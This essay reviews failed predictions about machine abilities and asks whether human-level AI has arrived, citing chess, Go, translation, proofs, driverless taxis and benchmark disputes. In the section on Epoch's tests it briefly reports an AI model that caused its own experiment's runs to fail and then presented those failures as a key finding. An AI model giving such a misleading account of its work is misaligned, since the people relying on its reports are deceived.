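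Levy's predictions held up only when he named a date. He also had a point about the lack of new ideas. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, and this speed achieved much of what he had expected to require a conceptual advance. Other experts were still unsure in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference couldn't agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

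In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought a program might manage it, but only if it had general intelligence, and then it would be as temperamental as a person. It might say, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He offered this as speculation and warned that he might change his mind.

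Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979. That same year, as Walsh points out, a program called BKG 9.8 beat the new world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, by 7–1, though dice matter so much in a short backgammon match that this was weaker evidence than the score suggests. Deep Blue later proved Hofstadter wrong by beating Kasparov without being able to talk about poetry or any other subject. Kasparov said after a loss to it that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table, which shows how easily even an expert can mistake good play for general intelligence.

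### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. About two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Deep Blue's approach wouldn't work for Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and a fan of the game, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer".

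Part of the reason was arithmetic. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from at each turn, and a Go player has about 200. The number of ways the game can continue for *n* moves is therefore roughly 35ⁿ in chess and 200ⁿ in Go:

| Moves ahead | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.6 billion |
| 14 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10³² |

Programs can discard most of these continuations without examining them, but a Go program looking fourteen moves ahead would still have had about 10¹⁶ left to consider. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take 10¹⁶ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or a year and a half, for one move.

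Even after all that, the program couldn't have identified the best position. A chess program can roughly evaluate a position by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. In Go the stones are all alike, and a single one can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Good players judge this by recognising patterns, which programmers found very hard to write down. David Fotland had put about 1,100 patterns into The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, yet Hut thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within months.

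In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take another ten years for a program to beat a top player, though he said he didn't like making predictions. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* also mentions a forecast of at least a decade, but for the first win over any professional under normal tournament conditions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. The win over Lee came about nineteen years after Hut predicted a wait of a hundred years, and about two years after Coulom predicted ten.

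AlphaGo got round both difficulties by learning. One neural network, trained at first on games between strong human players, picked out a few promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others. Another estimated who would win from a given position. The program still searched, but through far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

Fotland had correctly told the newspaper that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". In 2002, ChessBase's *Forget chess* wrongly described brute force as the most likely way for computers to win. The pessimists understood the game better, but they were thinking of programs whose patterns had to be written by hand.

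### Translation

The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was sceptical about machine translation almost from the start. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that a person needs imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and society to translate a novel well. Time's *Science* column reported that he had given up all hope that a machine could produce an acceptable translation of real literature. Six years later he argued that machines couldn't be trusted to translate a children's story either.

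The story is the one Dreyfus borrowed, in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. The full argument, from Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, runs as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator will almost always need a different word for each.
2. Readers choose the playpen because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
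3. The story doesn't mention these sizes, so a program can't find them by examining more of the surrounding words.
4. The program would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
5. Nobody can supply one, because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work such things out as they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make machines do the same.

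The third step was a reply to Warren Weaver, a mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver thought that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel said this was true only for intelligent readers. He also pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, though "pen" means something different in each, so a program that relied only on nearby words would get one of them wrong.

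Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, used the same toy-box sentence in her reply. Masterman (1959) set a lower target, fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic" translation, and argued that machines could reach it. Bar-Hillel preferred to keep the quality high and have a person correct the machine's output. He warned that a program which had done 80 per cent of the job was not nearly finished, because the rest would take many times as much effort and a few per cent would remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

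This was sensible advice for decades. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but his argument goes wrong between the third and fifth steps, where he assumes that someone would have to put that knowledge into the machine by hand. The story doesn't give the size of a playpen, but a vast number of other texts contain clues about what people keep in boxes and put in pens. Language models learn from those texts, so nobody has to compile the encyclopedia. A model also doesn't need a separate entry for every number of chairs, since it can calculate an answer when the question comes up, much as Bar-Hillel said people do.

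How good the machines now are is easiest to see at WMT, an annual conference that runs a translation competition. Annotators mark the errors in each system's output, and they also mark a human translation without treating it as correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the rankings. In 2022 and 2023 a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs they could check. In 2024 none did:

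| 2024 language pair | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| English to German (two human translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 |

These results don't show that machines translate better than the best people. Over the three years, annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human segments, depending on the language pair, so some of the human translations were probably rather poor. The texts may also have been too easy. The organisers' report on the following year's contest, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

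In 1960 Bar-Hillel said that fully automatic, high-quality translation wouldn't come "in the foreseeable future", and he was right for as far ahead as anyone could reasonably have foreseen. He also made the much stronger claim that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out which meaning of "pen" was intended, which any current chatbot can do. His 1954 doubt about translating literature is harder to judge, because counting errors doesn't tell us whether a translated novel is any good.

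### Original mathematics

The doubts about mathematics were less definite. Turing answered critics who said that a machine could never do anything really new. Dreyfus expected digital computers to make only a little progress in the harder parts of mathematics. Max Newman's test was clearer, since it required a machine to solve problems for which nobody knew a method.

By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Wiblin treats this as one of the year's main pieces of evidence about AI. Two results from the end of the year are even more striking, and people contributed much more to one than to the other.

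The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense when s is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, and there is a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, a simple formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than a fixed multiple of √x log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

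On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

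People did much less of the work on the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator T is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and respects addition and scaling. The problem is whether T always maps some smaller space M, containing more than just zero, into itself. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, two or more, such an M always exists, because T has at least one direction that it only rescales, and the line in that direction can be M. In infinitely many dimensions, T may have no such direction. For decades nobody knew whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (the standard infinite version of ordinary space) had a suitable closed M.

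The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without one. People had posed the problem and developed the theory around it. According to an article that month in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

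These results refute Dreyfus's forecast and meet Newman's test about as well as anything could. A sceptic could still deny that machines are original by arguing that people asked both questions, and that asking a good question is the most creative part of mathematics. Neither result tests that argument, which differs from the claim critics made in 1950.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He has built robots for decades, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. At the time, many readers thought he was very pessimistic.

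His latest yearly scorecard, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that the predictions have held up "pretty well", though they were on the whole slightly too optimistic. In the middle of 2026 he judged several more of them early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The main ones about cars and robots are:

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened |
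|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and restricted hours | 2021 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in some part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo had something very like this by the end of 2024 |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | No demonstration by mid-2026 |
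| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, steps and clutter included | 2026 | No demonstration by mid-2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one of these by mid-2026 |

For comparison, Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by executives around 2017. Eighteen have passed their deadlines, and none has come true.

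A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right. Anyone who had answered "no earlier than 2100" to everything would have an almost perfect record by now. Brooks deserves credit because he gave fairly near dates when the people building the machines were giving nearer ones. He also predicted that some things would happen by a given date, and some of those predictions failed. For example, he expected people to be using conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, and he now marks that as too optimistic.

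He also grades his own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2018 he wrote that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success for that prediction, even though they are themselves deep learning.

The taxi that goes anywhere is the hardest case to judge. Brooks admits that Waymo offers a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he gave. He doesn't count his prediction as a miss, because people can help the cars remotely and Waymo still chooses the exact place where it picks him up. It is fair to object that remote help falls short of what companies promised in 2017. But in 2026 he relaxed his prediction about fifty cities so that services with remote helpers would count. If he applied the same rule here, the pick-up points would be his only remaining reason not to call the prediction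 clearly wrong.

### Where driverless services stand

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks describes several groups of people who support them. Some talk to passengers. Others look at the camera images when a car needs help and send it instructions, which observers believe happens every few miles, though Waymo doesn't publish a figure. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open.

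During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars had too few human helpers. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that some cars stood waiting and blocked the streets.

A month earlier, an empty Waymo had tried to squeeze past a delivery lorry parked outside Brooks's house with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back. Fearing for the lorry driver, Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more before turning round, probably after a person had stepped in remotely. Brooks thinks any human driver would have understood the situation at once.

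Waymo's service has grown all the same. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But Waymo had withdrawn from freeways in May after several safety incidents. On 11 November California barred it from the state's freeways because several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix, according to *Carscoops*.

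Its American rivals are well behind. Amazon's Zoox covers small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that it was still not really open to the public. He also wrote that Tesla's taxis had a person in the car or following right behind it.

Driverless taxis operate on the streets of some cities, with people on call. A prediction in 2018 that they would never exist would have been wrong, as would a promise that they would be everywhere by now.

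### What the failed predictions have in common

Chess and Go turned out not to require general intelligence, although people had thought they would. Hofstadter explicitly made this claim about chess. The New York Times wrote that a computer Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but the original AlphaGo could only play Go.

This explanation fits translation and mathematics less well. Bar-Hillel said that translation needed broad knowledge of the world, and the systems that now translate best have that knowledge. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes code and answers letters. Perhaps a narrow program could have done these things too, but that isn't how it happened. A sceptic who thought that both tasks required fairly general ability may have been right, and mistaken only in thinking that machines could never have it.

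In all four cases, forecasters mistakenly treated the failure of existing methods as a limit on machines, or as a reason to think success was a century away. They described those methods accurately. Levy saw no new ideas in chess programming, Hut saw that a beginner could soon beat any existing Go program, and Bar-Hillel saw that nobody could write down everything a reader knows.

The tasks also suited computers unusually well. Go has a clear winner, and a computer can check a proof in Lean line by line. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that how much feedback a task provides is the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest, because developers can automatically reward the attempts that work. Translation has no such check, but it has an enormous supply of examples.

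This was partly because of what researchers chose to work on. Brooks explains in his essay on the origins of AI that in the early days it was very hard to connect a computer to a camera or a mechanical arm, so researchers turned to games, algebra and logic. The critics then argued about the same tasks, so many of the famous predictions about what machines would never do concern mental tasks rather than physical ones.

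Brooks's successful predictions are nearly all about tasks people do on their feet. He notes that a nine-year-old can carry a light parcel up an unfamiliar flight of steps and put it in a kind of box they have never seen before. Humanoid robots can dance and turn somersaults, but they have practised those exact movements on hard floors, and a towel on the ground is a hazard to them. Robots can't learn to lift elderly people by trial and error, because the failed attempts would injure people. Like other shortages of practice, this is a reason to expect delay rather than permanent failure, so the sceptics' good record here is for predicting dates. Brooks expects robots' hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036, but he doesn't say they always will.

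### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Many AI researchers complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. After Deep Blue won at chess, many people objected that IBM had tailored its methods to one narrow problem, and proposed Go as a better test of intelligence. A machine then won at Go. Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think* quotes Hofstadter's later view that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He said it told us nothing about how people play.

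The reply is that chess was a poor stand-in for what people really wanted to measure. In people, skill at chess goes at least loosely with other mental abilities. If only a generally intelligent machine could have beaten Kasparov, beating him would have been excellent evidence of general intelligence. But Deep Blue won without general intelligence, so the victory became almost no evidence of it. Critics who stopped treating chess as a test were responding to what they had learned.

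I think this reply is right, but critics don't always accept what follows from it. Hofstadter was entitled to say that Deep Blue shed little light on the mind. But he had also been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence, and anyone who has made that mistake should be less confident about the next task. A critic who says that chess needs general intelligence, then says it of Go, translation and mathematics in turn, has made the same kind of mistake four times, even if each change of test was reasonable when it happened.

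Enthusiasts have the reverse problem, because those who had called chess or Go a test of real intelligence then had to explain why the winning machine was so limited. Companies have also changed what counts as success. When Brooks made his predictions, a self-driving car meant one that a family might own and send anywhere without human help. The phrase now usually means a taxi that operates in one of a few cities and can request help from a person.

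## Has human-level AI already arrived?

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described it as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). If they are right, everyone who said that nobody would ever build human-level AI was wrong.

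Neither man defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", but Brockman gave a personal impression and didn't check Astra against that definition.

Huang had already announced once that year that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. His claim could still be true, but nobody can check it without knowing what he meant by AGI.

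### Definitions that today's systems meet, or nearly meet

Before Astra came out, others had already claimed that human-level AI had arrived. Early in 2026, a group of philosophers and scientists argued in *Nature* that current systems already qualify. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Their definition required only generality, and their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

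Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting the next word is an unusual task, because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. In language models, he says, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated. They are more separate in people, since someone who loses the power of speech through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics.

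This definition sets no standard of quality, so a program that attempted every task and did them all badly would still count as general. Few of the people who said human-level AI would never be created would accept such a program as proof that they were wrong.

Two of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term think today's models fall short. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. His standard concerns how a machine learns rather than how well it performs. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. Human-level AI doesn't have to surpass Goertzel, so this second point doesn't rule Astra out, though it leaves open how many things he can do that Astra can't.

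Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on computers. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of tasks and concluded that it was "almost" AGI.

In one test, Fable turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions, but the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt. In another, Mollick asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need twenty minutes of human attention a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to parks and water projects planned by local governments.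 It read the agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had handed in the plan, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

The weaknesses were mostly in taste. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but did not identify either one itself.

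### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's known results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Turing test; the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain; and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities in the comparison. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

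Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many subjects. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. These scores don't measure how close Astra is to human ability. A typical person would score far below 57 per cent on the exam but would find many of the computer tasks routine.

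The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Huang's statement, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The best results of several systems can be combined to show what AI in general can do, but not to show that Astra is AGI.

The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had already agreed on. They had said that if a system could do at least eight, that would be strong evidence that its intelligence was general. Because the list was public before Huang spoke, it is harder for either side to change the standard now.

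### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most publicised result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. It scores machines partly on how few actions they need on each level compared with the median for the people who finished.

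In its launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a score of 62.7 per cent for the same model. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that tells a model what is happening in the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize ran Astra with its standard harness and again with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a model's memory. It repeated both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

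| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | With adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

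Lost reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap for Astra. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to lose, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the earlier part of the game is a likely reason.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score, and OpenAI did advertise only that one. But the adapter doesn't contain the solutions to the games. It lets the model remember what it was doing, as the human players could. A test that made people write notes but erased their memory of their own reasoning after every move would be a poor measure of their intelligence.

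ARC Prize also has good reasons to keep the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions. It thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions by taking good notes. The lower score is therefore useful for comparing models with each other, though the higher one is a fairer comparison with people. Even the lower score may match or exceed the human average, since OpenAI estimates the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

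With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize's expectation that machines would go on needing much more exploration than people, even in games they could win, quickly proved wrong. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

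ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, just as efficiently, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it isn't changing its standard now.

### Is "AGI" an empty idea?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the question itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their business or ideology. They think the term helps executives attract public and private money and avoid accountability for present harms.

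Their best example is a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is precise, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence because a company could give away a very intelligent system or make a fortune from a much less intelligent one.

Hanna and Bender's criticism fits Huang's announcement well. But Mollick and ARC Prize each say what they mean by AGI and then look for evidence, so the criticism doesn't show that every claim about AGI is empty. Sceptics also can't use it to argue that AGI will never exist, because if the concept were empty, that claim would be as meaningless as the claim that AGI has arrived.

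In 2025, Hanna and Bender also described chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That roughly describes how training starts, but it is a bad guide to what the finished models can do. One of them turned a keyboard into a games console, which someone relying on that description would not have expected.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, reject the comparison for a different reason. They say people and machines can't be placed on a single scale. People learn continuously through their bodies and have needs of their own, while AI models have neither bodies nor needs, yet outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract. This is a good argument against giving each an overall score for intelligence, but judging whether AI is human-level doesn't require such a score, since one can compare a machine with a typical person task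 by task.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more specific objection in July 2026, about robots and continuous data. Text consists of separate tokens, so a language model can assign a probability to every possible next one. A robot's camera or hand produces measurements that vary smoothly, and nobody can list every possible next second of video. Methods that work on text may therefore not be enough for a machine that must act in the physical world.

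Driverless taxis show that machines can already do something useful with continuous data, at least on city streets and with people on call to help. Household robots are better evidence for LeCun's objection, though their failures so far are a reason to expect delay rather than to conclude that machines will never succeed.

### How models did at Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on the work its own staff do. Benchmarks usually consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this makes models look more useful than they are. On GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts, but AI's effects on the economy were still modest.

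In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, gave AI systems three real tasks: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from data he supplied, and copying a finished article onto two websites. They failed at all three. The website worked but gave wrong results, and the article still wasn't worth keeping after about forty comments from Ho. One agent successfully copied the main text of the finished article but made up the footnotes.

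Epoch then built a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as employees do. Staff marked the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 per cent each.

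Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set such a low limit on the length of their output that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.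 They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A model can score well on such a list and still rarely produce anything usable. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
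| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so these aren't estimates for Epoch's tasks. But they show how steady improvement can seem to make no difference to a job for a long time and then quickly make a large difference.

Epoch's results are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace its staff, but they don't show that AI falls below the level of a typical person. Epoch's employees are specialists, and a typical person would fail most of these tasks too. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a study drops tasks once models can do them, the models will naturally fail most of what remains.

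### One system, three definitions

If AGI means doing most pen-and-paper tasks at least as well as a typical person, GPT-6 Astra almost certainly qualifies. Such tasks include answering questions, writing letters, translating, doing sums and solving puzzles. The model makes mistakes that a careful person would avoid, but so do most people, and the definition doesn't require it to do every task well. If the standard is an expert instead, Mollick's "almost" seems about right.

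By this first definition, anyone who said that no machine would ever reach human level was wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, who expected digital computers to fail at everyday language and riddles, was also wrong. John Searle would not be proved wrong, because he never denied that a machine could give the right answers.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, which covers most economically valuable work, and there is little evidence that Astra meets it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the index came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. That is about six times the earlier figure but still far from most of the projects. The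 index also includes only projects that people can deliver over the internet, which should suit AI better than nursing or plumbing.

AI benchmarks barely test most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more benchmark questions. Among the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners, only 12 do. Mercor sells expert help to AI companies, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

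"Most work" is also ambiguous. If every job consisted of ten equally valuable tasks, a machine that could do six of them in each job could do 60 per cent of the work but couldn't replace a single worker. An enthusiast could count tasks and say that AGI had arrived, while a sceptic could count jobs and say that it hadn't.

If the second definition is measured by whole jobs, the prediction that human-level AI will never arrive has not been disproved, nor has it been proved. By the same measure, Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work by 1980 was wrong, since they still can't do most of it.

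The third definition covers everything a person can do, including physical work. Astra plainly doesn't meet it, because it has no body and no robot it might control can yet get around nearly every home, let alone look after an elderly person in one. The prediction that AI will never reach human level in this sense has therefore also not been disproved.

It seems reasonable to count making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test of intelligence. Humanoid robots already have agile bodies, and the main thing they lack is the ability to deal with an unfamiliar room, which looks like a mental ability. One could object that a paralysed person can't make coffee either, but that person usually knows how to move about a kitchen and what to do there.

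Sceptics who now define human-level AI to include physical tasks may not have started with that definition. Geoffrey Jefferson demanded a sonnet, J. R. Lucas wrote about mathematical truths, and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote about translation. None of them said that the difficulty would lie in physical tasks such as carrying a parcel upstairs. Dreyfus has a better claim to this definition, because the body was central to his argument by 1972, but he had also expected machines without human bodies to have trouble with language.

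## How accurate have forecasts of human-level AI been?

Judging how accurate AI forecasts usually are requires a large collection that includes the unremarkable ones, because a few chosen quotations can make forecasters look foolish (Herbert Simon) or wise (I. J. Good on neural networks). Researchers have built such collections by searching for published forecasts and by surveying experts, and the two methods give noticeably different results.

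### Ninety-five published forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the best-known collection of predictions about AI for the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some sort of date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 and attributed 62 to experts in AI, software or a related field, and 33 to journalists, writers and other amateurs.

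Few of these people had named a single year, so Armstrong had to choose one for each forecast. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year by which a forecaster put the chance at 50 per cent. For a survey he took the median expert's answer, so dozens of people could count as one forecast. Some people had predicted superintelligence, or something a little short of human level, and he used their dates unchanged.

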